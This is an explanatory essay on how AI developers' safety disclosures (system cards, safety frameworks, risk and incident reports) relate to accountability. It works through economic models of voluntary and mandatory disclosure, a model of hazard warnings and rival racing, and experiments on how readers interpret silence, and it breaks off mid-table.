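# When safety disclosures hold AI developers to account: incentives, quality and confidential reporting

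## What AI developers disclose, and what accountability requires

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish documents about what those models can do, what dangers they pose and what the company has done about those dangers. For years they did this by choice, but the law now requires the largest of them to publish some of this information and to send some of it only to governments. Supporters often describe these documents as a way to hold developers to account, which is a stronger claim than saying that they inform people. Whether it is true depends on what the documents contain, who reads them and what those readers can do in response.

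### The documents

A developer usually publishes a system card on the day it releases a model. The developer's own staff write the card, which covers the model's capabilities, the safety tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Its readers include customers, researchers and journalists. "Model card" is the older name, and the two labels now overlap in practice, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies.

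A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names the dangers it will test for, the results that would trigger action and the action it would take. Its readers therefore include the staff who have to follow it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is reached when an AI system could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For each threshold, Anthropic describes the protections it plans to adopt itself and the argument for safety that it thinks every developer should have to make.

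In a risk report, a developer argues for a conclusion about how much danger its models pose overall, including models it uses internally, often before releasing them or without ever releasing them. Anthropic promises that its risk reports will connect capabilities, threat models (the specific ways a model might cause harm) and safeguards, and will explain whether the benefits justify the risk. An incident report is much shorter. A developer writes it after something has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model or the failure of a safeguard, and usually sends it first to a government office.

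The first of these disclosures was the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages for each trained model, giving its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. The proposal responded to failures such as commercial face recognition's disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. In 2022, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues) proposed the system card to cover several components working together, and Meta, their employer, aimed it at everyday users in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). OpenAI adopted the name for its image generator DALL·E 2, and credited both kinds of card as inspiration in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). In 2023 leading developers promised the White House, among other things, to work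 toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other. That commitment is quoted in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) by the NTIA, a US agency for telecommunications and information policy. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised frameworks of their own, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic's example. Disclosure requirements gained legal force in 2026, with California's SB 53 in January and fines under the EU's AI Act from August. California's legislature justified its law by saying that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", in a passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases.

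### Accountability as a relation

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model might use its card to pursue remedies, but a remedy takes more than a card. The standard account of what else it takes comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which asked whether European Union bodies answered to anyone, Mark Bovens (2007) complained that the word "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning. He defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For AI developers, the forum is an overseer: a regulator, court, customer, investor, board or the public.

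Two details of Bovens's definition matter for AI: sanctions must be possible but need not be imposed, and different bodies can ask the questions and impose the consequences. An ombudsman or audit office, for example, can often only expose a failing, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An external reviewer (an organisation outside the developer that checks its safety claims) can play the same part without the power to fine, provided that somebody with power reads the findings.

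Transparency alone does not amount to accountability. Bovens treats it as a prerequisite, since overseers need information, but publishing something does not by itself bring anyone in particular to scrutinise it. When a company voluntarily publishes a system card, it sets its own obligation and addresses the general public, and no reader can make it answer a follow-up question. The pressure on it comes mostly from customers, campaigners and the press. Bovens was unsure that this sort of pressure on public agencies amounted to full accountability, because the interest groups and panels behind it often cannot pass judgement or impose a sanction. Companies are a harder case than public agencies because public officials often have a formal duty to render account as part of their job, whereas a developer acquires one only through a statute, a contract or its own promise.

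In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, Jonathan Fox (2007) challenged the assumption that exposure produces accountability. He argued that transparency works through shame, and that the shameless may not mind exposure. He asked instead which kinds of transparency lead to which kinds of accountability, and under what conditions. Transparency is "opaque" when the information an institution releases does not reveal how it behaves in practice, and "clear" when it does. Accountability is "soft" when the institution only has to answer, and "hard" when sanctions or compensation may follow. In a later essay, *Rethinking what counts as accountability*, Fox looked for the missing links in the causal chain behind the saying that sunshine is the best disinfectant. *Does more transparency improve accountability?* (Zúñiga 2018), an evidence review from an anti-corruption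 helpdesk, gives him some empirical support. It found that transparency is sometimes a precondition of accountability, and that the link depends on how far people design the two to support each other.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in rules that require AI developers to describe their training data.

A disclosure rule has a specification gap when the information it demands cannot serve the rule's purpose. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information. A person who wants to know whether her own data was included would need some way to query the dataset, and no current policy provides one.

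An enforcement gap exists when the law requires disclosure but nobody makes sure that companies disclose truthfully. AB 2013 names no enforcing agency, and the penalty would probably be at most $2,500 per violation, compared with up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the EU's transparency rules. Shen and colleagues argue that ignoring the disclosure law can be the rational choice, because a developer that fully discloses its data gives evidence to copyright owners who may sue.

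Even accurate disclosures may change nothing, a problem called the impact gap. Readers may not understand them or may have no better product to switch to, or the company may comply with the letter of the rule without changing its behavior. After US food labels had to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting lowers a producer's risk of a penalty.

Some safety claims are easier to verify than claims about training data. Anyone with access to a released model can send it dangerous requests and count the refusals, whereas hardly anyone can reconstruct a dataset from the model trained on it. But outsiders cannot test claims about how the model behaved before the developer added safeguards, or about how the company monitors the models it uses in-house.

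### Four questions for a disclosure

These accounts suggest four things to ask of any safety disclosure:

1. Is the claim specific enough to be wrong?
2. Can someone check it?
3. Can an overseer understand it and use it?
4. Does anything follow if the claim is false, or if it is true and the conduct is bad?

Meta's model cards for two of its language models differ in how easily their descriptions of the training data could be shown to be wrong. According to NTIA, the card for LLaMA broke the data down by source, including 67% from one collection of web pages and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. Someone could discover an error in that breakdown. The card for LLaMA 2 described "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and added that none of the data came from Meta's own products or services. That assurance could be contradicted, but it is hard to think of a fact that would contradict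 the rest of the description.

The best evidence on checking comes from Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025). *Audit Cards* scored 20 reports of tests on advanced AI systems, from developers and outside testers, on how fully each gave the context a reader needs. The scores ran from 0 to 2 and covered only the reporting, not how well the tests were run. Readers could usually learn what the testers looked for, but seldom whether the testers were in a position to find it. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the tests covered, 0.35 on the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 on how the testers were chosen and paid.

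An organisation answers to several overseers that want different information and apply different standards, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes. A biosecurity specialist may need a table that a customer will skip. NTIA found that developers' documents varied so much in breadth and depth that readers could not compare models, or tell whether a developer had concealed missing information or did not have it. Shen and colleagues hope that intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits can turn dense documents into something that others can act on.

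The fourth question has two parts because a company can report its bad conduct truthfully and face no consequences. Anthropic's public log of changes to its framework (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that the company had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some of the tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The admission is specific and candid, but Anthropic itself judged the matter, found minimal risk and extended the testing interval to six months. The longer interval may well have been wise, since the company wanted to avoid rushed testing, but it is not a consequence in the usual sense.

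An invented example may make the questions more concrete. Suppose that one developer publishes this:

> We tested the model extensively for biological risk before release and are confident that the risk is low.

A second developer, with an identical model and identical results, publishes this:

> In March, 60 biology graduates without laboratory training wrote plans for producing a harmless virus that stands in for a dangerous one. Half used the model with its safeguards off and half used only a search engine. The model group averaged 41 out of 100 and the search group 38, with a standard deviation of 20 in each. Under our safety framework, we do not release a model that raises the average by 15 points or more. An outside laboratory marked the plans without knowing which group wrote them, and it holds the originals.

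No discovery could prove the first developer wrong, because "extensively" and "low" have no agreed meaning. The second has made half a dozen statements that could turn out false, and has given readers enough detail to calculate the uncertainty in its result. With 30 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/30), or about 5.2 points. The 95% confidence interval around the 3-point gain runs from roughly −7 to +13, just below the trigger of 15. With ten people in each group, it would have run from about −16 to +22, and a regulator could have learned almost nothing from the same 3-point gain. Readers cannot tell these situations apart if a developer leaves out the group size.

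Checking the statement is harder. The public cannot repeat the trial because it has no access to the model with its safeguards off, so it has to rely on the laboratory, and the statement does not disclose who paid the laboratory. A regulator can still compare 13 with 15, and a journalist can explain the comparison to everyone else. But the specific statement does little more than the vague one to ensure that the company faces consequences. A court might impose a penalty for an invented number, but if the gain had been 25 points and no law bound the company to its framework, it could have raised the trigger to 30 and released the model anyway.

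Selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable facts without the unfavourable ones, can pass the first question and still mislead. The second developer might have run five such trials and published only the one with the mildest result, and every sentence would still be true. An outsider could detect this only with a list of all the trials.

### In full, with redactions, or in confidence

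By being specific, the second developer has shown rivals how it runs its tests, and the plans might help someone who wants to make a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this the transparency-security trade-off, because disclosing information allows accountability but also lets people exploit it. The problem dates back to the model card proposal, in which Mitchell and colleagues exempted proprietary training techniques from disclosure.

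A developer can therefore disclose in three ways. It can publish a document in full. It can publish a redacted version, as Anthropic does with its risk reports to protect details of its training methods and of the organisations it works with. Or it can report confidentially to a regulator or another chosen recipient, so that the public and competitors never see the report. NTIA gives information about large training runs as an example of what might go to government this way. The same facts may be disclosed in more than one way. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies should reveal about the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of models they use in-house. The list is meant both for public system cards and for the private periodic reports that new laws require.

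The form of a disclosure determines who can ask the four questions. Full publication makes errors most likely to be found, but it also gives the developer the most reason to write vaguely. When a document is redacted, someone outside the company needs to read the full version to tell whether a passage was cut because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. A confidential report can include the most detail and go directly to the regulator that can fine the developer, but the public cannot see whether the regulator asked any questions about it. Bovens describes chains of delegation in government in which each link oversees another and is itself overseen, and a regulator that receives confidential reports also needs oversight.

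### Competition and reputation

Competition is one pressure on what developers disclose, whichever form they choose. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Readers can't tell how much each reason mattered. Competition also affects how developers act, and therefore what they can report. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the industry moves. It therefore no longer commits to doing unilaterally everything it recommends for the industry.

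Reputation gives developers reasons both to disclose information and to hide or distort it. Mitchell and colleagues expected it to favour openness, because customers who can compare models will want the ones whose makers tell them more. Staufer and colleagues stress that developers have a stake in favourable results, and that companies under evaluation, in AI as in other fields, have strong incentives to game the tests and influence the reports. Which incentive is stronger depends a good deal on how readers interpret missing information. A company gains little by hiding a bad result if readers take the omission as an admission, but it benefits if they overlook the omission or assume it has an innocent cause.

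## Formal models of why developers reveal or withhold

Since about 1980, economists have studied how readers should interpret missing information. Most of their models concern sellers of ordinary products or managers with news about earnings, but a developer that knows more than its readers about the dangers of an AI model is in much the same position. Proving that a conclusion follows from a formal model's assumptions doesn't show that those assumptions hold for any real company, and some of the best-known conclusions change a good deal when a single assumption is dropped.

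### Unraveling

Suppose that many developers each know their own model's safety score, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Readers do not know the scores and have to estimate them, and each developer wants readers' estimate of its score to be as high as possible. A developer can publish proof of its score or stay silent, but it cannot publish a false score.

If nobody publishes, the best estimate for everyone is the average, 50. A developer with a score of 80 can then gain 30 points by publishing, and every other developer above 50 also gains something. Once they have all published, only developers between 0 and 50 are silent, so sensible readers lower their estimate for silent developers to 25. Now everyone above 25 wants to publish, the estimate falls to 12.5, and so on, until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain. Economists call this unraveling.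 The rounds are only an illustration, since in the formal models everyone reasons through to the end at once.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, are the standard sources. Milgrom imagines a salesman who holds several facts about a product. He may be as vague as he likes ("it scored at least 70", when it scored 90) but may not say anything false. Milgrom's proof, which he describes as essentially Grossman's, needs no rounds:

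1. The salesman could always report everything exactly, so whatever he reports instead must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full truth would.
2. If some of his reports did strictly better than the truth, the buyer would overestimate the product on average.
3. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy does not overestimate on average.
4. So no report does better than the full truth, and the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase.

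The buyer's attitude in this equilibrium is one of "extreme skepticism": from every vague report, she concludes the worst that is consistent with it.

The result needs four assumptions: readers can verify what a firm publishes, publishing is free, readers know that the firm has the information, and they infer the worst if the firm does not publish it. Milgrom acknowledges that the third is strong, writing that in effect the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also has to rule out an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman therefore makes only empty ones. He thinks it unreasonable that a buyer would ignore precise and relevant information. That is fair for someone choosing a product, but perhaps less so for a regulator without the staff to read a long technical document.

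A variation of the model in the same article more closely resembles a system card. The buyer can take in only some of the facts, say 10 out of 40, and the salesman reports the 10 most favourable. This selective disclosure does not fool the buyer, who assumes that each of the other 30 facts is no better than the worst of the 10. She can do this only because she knows that there are 40. Someone reading a system card that does not list every test cannot make the same correction. Milgrom suggested that others study the case where nobody can verify how many facts the salesman has.

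### When disclosure has a cost

Verrecchia (1983) relaxed the assumption that disclosure costs nothing. A firm that publishes may have to pay for verification or suffer a proprietary cost because competitors learn from the document. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) restates Verrecchia's condition in a form that makes an example easy to work out.

Let publishing cost every developer c points. A developer with score x publishes if x − c is greater than the value that readers give to silence. If everyone below some threshold t stays silent, the silent developers' scores average t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

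t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

When the cost of publishing is c = 10, developers with scores below 20 stay silent, and readers value a silent developer at 10. A developer with a score of 15 would net 5 points by publishing, so it prefers to stay silent and get 10. If the cost reaches 50, no developer publishes.

In this version, readers still estimate silent developers' scores at 10 rather than 50, but they can no longer tell a score of 1 from a score of 19. The four-fifths of developers with the best scores disclose them and lose 10 points each by doing so, an average loss of 8 across the whole group. Readers' estimates still average 50, as they would if everyone kept quiet, so developers would do better as a group if they all agreed to stay silent. Any benefit from disclosure goes to the people who use the information.

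The threshold of 2c does not depend on how widely the scores vary. If they ran from 0 to 1,000, the same cost would lead 2% of developers to withhold their scores, instead of 20%. Bertomeu and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given cost, firms disclose more when their quality is more uncertain.

They also show that a disclosure cost need not lead to any silence, contrary to a common belief. In the uniform example, a developer at 5 can gain at most 2.5 points by distinguishing itself from those below it, which is not worth a cost of 10. But the worst performers may be far worse than the rest. Bertomeu and colleagues work through a distribution with a heavy lower tail, in which firms below any low threshold are on average one unit worse than a firm at the threshold. If disclosure costs less than one unit, no firm has a reason to stay silent. If readers think the silent developers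 may include a few catastrophically careless ones, even a mediocre developer has good reason to show that it is not among them.

So far readers have drawn the right conclusion from silence. Suppose instead that half of them simply assume that a silent developer is average, and give it 50. Silence is now worth the mean of t/2 and 50, which is t/4 + 25. With a cost of 10 the condition becomes

t − 10 = t/4 + 25, so t ≈ 47.

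When some readers are trusting, nearly half the developers stay silent, compared with a fifth when all readers are sceptical. Even if publishing were free, a third would still stay silent. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, which models markets for risky products, reaches a similar conclusion. When a small fraction of consumers always buy as if the product were very safe, makers of safer and less safe products both earn higher profits and have less reason to disclose. Laboratory experiments can test how many readers are this trusting.

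Information from other sources also affects developers' incentive to stay silent. If an outside body truthfully announces which developers score above 40, readers know that a silent developer in this group scores between 40 and a new disclosure threshold, which is 60 when the cost of disclosure is 10. A developer at 50 that used to publish now stays silent, while developers below 40 behave as before. Readers therefore have less information overall, because they can no longer tell 41 from 59. Chen and Jin (2026) model this kind of crowding out in *When Public Signals Backfire* and find that the loss is greatest when the public signal is moderately informative, which means it is good enough to change what people believe about a silent firm but too noisy to replace what the firm would have told them. A developer's general reputation for carefulness might well have this effect.

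The threat of regulation, by contrast, encourages disclosure, because withholding information can lead to regulation. According to *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019), firms respond by voluntarily disclosing more, but mostly just enough to prevent regulation. In many cases, this prevents regulation only if some firms disclose more than others, and each firm would rather leave the extra disclosure to a competitor. This may be one reason self-regulation fails.

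### When a developer may have nothing to disclose

In 1985 Dye relaxed the assumption that readers know the firm has the information. A company that has never tested for a danger cannot prove that it has no results, and a company with bad results can pretend it never tested. NTIA faced this difficulty with the gaps in AI developers' documents.

The effect is large even when publishing costs nothing. Suppose that half of all developers have no test results, and that these developers are average, with a mean of 50. The rest know their scores and publish if they are above t. Readers value silence at the average for everyone who is silent, and with free disclosure this value is also the threshold:

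t = [½ × 50 + ½ × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [½ + ½ × (t/100)], so t ≈ 41.

A developer that knows its score is 35 can stay silent, and readers cannot distinguish it from developers that have no results. If only one developer in ten lacks results, the threshold for disclosure is still about 24, and roughly two-thirds of the silent developers are withholding a result. Readers who know this can correctly estimate the silent group's average score, but cannot tell which developers in it are withholding results.

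Bertomeu and colleagues show that Verrecchia's and Dye's models are special cases of one theory. Each firm has its own cost of disclosure, which outsiders cannot see, and readers know only how the costs vary across firms. If every firm has the same cost, the result is Verrecchia's model. If the cost is zero for some firms and infinite for others, the result is Dye's, because having no evidence is equivalent to finding it infinitely expensive to disclose. In every version the value of silence, P, satisfies

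P = E[x | x < P + c],

which means that P is the average quality of those firms whose quality falls short of P plus their own cost.

This equation can have more than one solution. In one example from Bertomeu and colleagues, every firm has a cost of 3, and readers could value silence at about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. Several solutions are possible because readers' beliefs can lead firms to behave as readers expect. If readers believe that only poor firms stay silent, middling firms disclose to avoid being taken for poor ones. If readers believe that middling firms stay silent too, silence is less damaging, and middling firms do stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the outcome with the least disclosure is the most plausible, since every firm that would benefit from a more favorable interpretation of silence has a reason to propose it. The meaning of a gap in a system card may therefore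 depend partly on convention.

Costs that vary from firm to firm also explain why companies often publish bad news, whereas in the older models no firm ever discloses news below the threshold. To estimate how much costs must vary to account for this, Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies whose managers could forecast earnings. The average forecast was 0.21 standard deviations better than analysts expected, so managers tended to hold back bad news, but plenty of forecasts were worse than expected. In the same units, the estimated cost of disclosing averaged about 1.8 and had a standard deviation of about 4. Because costs varied so much, silence was only weak evidence of bad news and lowered the estimate of a firm's earnings by just 0.11 standard deviations.

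These figures depend on the assumption that a firm's cost of disclosing is unrelated to its news. When Bertomeu and colleagues drop that assumption, many combinations of costs fit the data equally well. The assumption would be risky for AI, because a developer that has found an alarming capability is more likely than others to have built an advanced model, and so has more to lose if rivals find out.

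### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, argue that making firms publish their test results is better for consumers, given what the firms already know. But firms also decide how much to test, and they test more when they are free to withhold bad results.

The example shows how strong this effect might be. When half the developers have no results and silence is worth about 41, a developer that runs a test will be valued at its score if the score is above 41, and at 41 otherwise. On average, testing leaves it about 17 points better off, so it will run any test that costs less than that. If developers instead have a duty to publish all results, and everyone obeys, a silent developer must be one that has not tested, so readers value it at 50. A developer that does test must publish whatever it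 finds, and its score will also average 50, so it gains nothing by testing and even a cheap test is not worth running. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the duty discourages enough testing, it defeats itself, because firms end up with little information to disclose.

The arithmetic exaggerates because it leaves out developers' other reasons to test, which include fixing what they find, satisfying large customers and avoiding lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell themselves show that the conclusion depends on liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to pay less for a risky product, so the firm has no reason to hide the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. It is unclear how far this applies to an AI accident that does more damage than the developer can pay for.

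Lawmakers can also require the tests themselves, but then someone has to judge whether a company tested hard enough to find anything. Researchers face a related difficulty when they compare companies under different rules. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites a study by Friehe and Schulte on how mandatory and voluntary disclosure affect firms' decisions to test. Ding argues that if a new duty changes which tests companies run, a change in what they publish reflects both what they looked for and what they were willing to reveal.

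### Ding's model of warnings and rivals

The models described so far take the proprietary cost as given. Ding, an economist at Renmin University of China, derives it from how a rival behaves after reading the disclosure. His motivating case is Anthropic's warning in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped the people who had to fix the software, but it also revealed to competitors that such a model existed.

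The model has two laboratories, A and B. A has just finished a safety evaluation. Unlike B, it knows whether its own research is advanced and whether the evaluation produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If A has such evidence, it can issue a public warning or stay silent. Otherwise it must stay silent. A warning proves the hazard is real but does not directly reveal how advanced A's research is. Defenders respond to a warning by patching software or tightening access, which makes an accident less likely. B sees only whether A has issued a warning, and decides whether to keep to its planned pace or speed up its next investment, for example by starting a training run earlier.

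A's payoff from warning is b − k, and it loses a further K if B speeds up. The benefit b is everything A gains from the warning, including any outside reward and a lower risk of an accident that would hurt both laboratories. The reporting cost k varies at random and covers work such as validating the evidence and removing dangerous details. The loss K is larger for an advanced laboratory because it has a lead to protect.

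B's payoff from speeding up is v − c − h. The commercial gain, v, is larger if A is advanced and the market is still open to a competitor that catches up. Speeding up always reduces the payoff by c, and by a further h if the hazard is confirmed, because speeding up is riskier when the danger is real. A warning therefore gives B a reason to slow down. It also gives B a reason to speed up, because advanced projects produce alarming findings more often, so the warning makes it more likely that A is advanced.

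Ding's numerical illustration uses these values, in arbitrary units:

- A gains b = 4 from a warning. Its reporting cost k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.
- If B speeds up, A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not.
- B gains 10 from speeding up if A is advanced and nothing if it is not. It pays 3, plus another 3 if the hazard is real.
- One project in five produces evidence of a hazard. Of these projects 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the others.

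After a warning, speeding up costs B 6 in total and brings in 10 only if A is advanced, so it is worth doing if B puts the chance of that at 60% or more.

If B never speeds up after a warning, both kinds of laboratory warn equally often and 70% of warnings come from advanced ones, so B should speed up. If B always speeds up, an advanced laboratory warns only if its reporting cost is below 4 − 3 = 1, whereas a less advanced one warns if its cost is below 4 − 1 = 3. Advanced laboratories then send only 44% of the warnings, so B should keep to its planned pace. In equilibrium, B speeds up after 61% of warnings. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, which makes B indifferent between speeding up and keeping to its planned pace. Among laboratories with evidence of a hazard, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others issue a warning.

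Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose from the same reaction by a rival. Given the same evidence, a laboratory with a reporting cost of 3 warns if it is behind and stays silent if it is ahead. A rival that understands this infers less progress from a warning but does not doubt that the hazard is real. In the model, rivals decide at random whether to speed up. Companies do not literally do this, but Ding gets similar behaviour from a version in which rivals differ in how much speeding up costs them.

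Paying laboratories to issue warnings brings in more warnings, but it also makes B speed up more often. The payment increases warnings from advanced laboratories proportionally more, so if B did nothing different, their share of warnings would rise above 60%. This gives B more reason to speed up, and it does so more often until enough advanced laboratories are deterred to bring the share back to 60%. Warnings become more frequent, and so does B's speeding up after each one. These two effects multiply, so within this range the overall chance that B speeds up grows with the square of b. An official who checked only the number of warnings, their technical accuracy and the mix of laboratories behind them would conclude that the scheme was working well.

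The effect on safety depends on how much a warning lowers the risk of an accident and how much a rival's rush raises it. In Ding's example, a warning lowers the risk by 3 percentage points and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4, so warnings help as long as B speeds up after fewer than three in four of them. Without reporting, the overall chance of an accident is 3.6%. The table compares several arrangements, using figures from Ding or calculated from his formulas.

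| Arrangement | Advanced laboratories that report | Other laboratories that report | Chance that B speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, no outside reward (b = 0.75) | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| Public warnings, safest reward (b = 2.475) | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| Public warnings, larger reward (b = 4) | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
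| Public warnings, very large reward (b = 7) | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |
| Public and confidential channels (b = 4 for public warnings) | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.159 |

The first row illustrates a result that does not depend on Ding's numbers. If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, it will not warn when the rival's reaction would cancel out the benefit. So if it warns despite the downsides, the warning must make an accident less likely. This reasoning fails if the laboratory has other reasons to warn, such as subsidies, publicity or legal protection. It also fails if the warning protects the laboratory's own users but provokes a race that endangers everyone else.

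Yet without a reward, laboratories warn too rarely, because they ignore the harm that an accident would do to others. When a laboratory's own stake in avoiding accidents is small, as it is here, the safest policy is a limited reward. The first row also allows a worse outcome, in which nobody warns because B would take any warning as proof that A is ahead. Ding considers this outcome fragile, because a less advanced laboratory has less to fear from B's reaction and so more reason to warn, and B should realise this.

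### What a confidential channel changes

In the last row of the table, laboratory A can still warn publicly, but it can also send its evidence to defenders through a confidential channel that B cannot observe. The confidential channel reaches fewer defenders, so it cuts the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3 and is worth 3.75 to A instead of 4.

An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially, but avoids a loss of 3 if B would have sped up in response to a public warning. It is therefore indifferent between the two channels when the chance of B speeding up is 0.25/3, or about 8%. If B reacted more often, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and B would have no reason to react. This keeps the chance of B speeding up at about 8%, down from 61% before. About a third of the advanced laboratories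 that report do so confidentially, while the rest and all the less advanced ones still warn publicly. Advanced laboratories still account for 60% of public warnings, as they did with the subsidy.

The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. Only about a fifth of the new reduction comes from the confidential reports themselves. Most of it comes from public warnings, which become more frequent and much less likely to set off a race. Under Ding's formulas, the confidential channel alone would reduce risk by about 0.125 points, far more than public warnings alone with the same reward but less than both channels together. The absolute improvement is small, with overall accident risk falling from about 3.58% to 3.44%.

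All of this assumes that the channel never leaks. In this equilibrium only advanced laboratories report in confidence, so if B learned that A had filed a report, even without seeing its contents, B would know that A was ahead and would speed up. A public warning leaves the chance that A is ahead at 60%. A regulator running such a channel would therefore need to protect the fact that a company had reported as carefully as the contents of the report.

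Ding chose the values behind the percentages for illustration, and nobody has measured them for real AI companies. Other results are more robust. A larger reward still raises both the number of warnings and the pursuit per warning when Ding varies the pattern of reporting costs and lets rivals differ from one another. When rivals differ, the advanced share of warnings is no longer exactly constant, but it rises by less than it would if rivals did not react. The direction of the whole effect depends on B still being able to overcome A's lead. If A were too far ahead to catch, news of its progress would discourage B, and advanced laboratories would have an extra reason to speak up. Ding notes that this happens in other recent models of research races, where firms announce breakthroughs to deter their rivals.

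The model also assumes that outsiders can check the evidence, so laboratory A cannot invent a hazard to look impressive, and B never doubts that the danger is real. If warnings were unverifiable, a laboratory might exaggerate a danger to attract attention, and neither defenders nor rivals would know how much to believe. Ding also leaves out direct reports of capability, although Anthropic's announcement included benchmark results, from which a competitor could learn how well Anthropic's system performed.

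Compulsory reporting removes A's choice, but its effect depends on whether A reports publicly or in confidence. If A had to publish every hazard it found, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and B would always speed up. On Ding's figures, this would raise the risk of an accident by 0.2 percentage points. If A had to report every hazard to defenders in confidence, and nothing leaked, the risk would fall by 0.4 points, more than under any arrangement in the table. But this duty applies only to hazards A has already found, and A would have a new reason not to look for more if reporting harmed its interests. Ding suggests requiring companies to give confidential logs of their evaluations to an oversight body or outside evaluator, which could compare them with the warnings the companies choose to publish.

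## Experiments on readers, silence and auditors

In the formal models, a developer's decision to stay silent depends on how readers interpret silence. Their interpretation is hard to measure outside a laboratory, because researchers usually do not know what the silent party is hiding either. In an experiment, researchers know what is hidden and can compare it with what readers infer.

### How people interpret silence

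Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unraveling prediction with a simple game. A sender with private information chooses whether to disclose it, and a receiver responds to the disclosure or to its absence. The researchers also asked both players what they believed, to distinguish bad reasoning from sensible action on a mistaken belief.

Whether a sender should disclose depends on how she expects receivers to respond to silence. Suppose the information is a whole number from 1 to 5. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high guess. With complete unraveling, receivers would guess 1 after silence. But a sender with a 2 who expects them to guess 2.5 should keep quiet, and doing so is not a mistake if her expectation is correct.

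Jin and colleagues found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and on average those expectations were correct. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld unless they received repeated feedback.

This is bad news for voluntary disclosure, because the game makes unraveling easy. The receiver knows that the sender has the information, whereas readers of a system card often don't know whether the developer has it. Developers can also watch how customers and journalists react to each card, but readers rarely find out what a card left out. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, discussed the research and argued that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

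### Choosing between AI systems

Readers also have to decide what to do with true but incomplete information. Erlei, Cau and colleagues studied this in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) with 330 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person made ten decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, for each correct answer.

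Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected unaided people to be right about 55% of the time, based on earlier studies. All the bad systems had poor training data, but a third of them had high accuracy scores, as a real system might if it did well on a benchmark and then failed on new cases. Only bad systems had low scores, but a system with a high score could be good or bad. Participants knew how often a bad system would have a high score.

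Some participants saw only the systems' names. Under partial disclosure, others also saw the accuracy score. Under full disclosure, participants saw the quality of the training data too and could identify the good systems with certainty. The pool contained three, six or nine bad systems. The researchers assigned 50 people to each combination of disclosure level and number of bad systems, but tested full disclosure on only 30 people and only with nine bad systems. The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stick to it.

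The table shows how much the accuracy scores should have helped and how much they did. The first figure is calculated from the experiment's parameters, and the second from the reported earnings, converted into correct answers.

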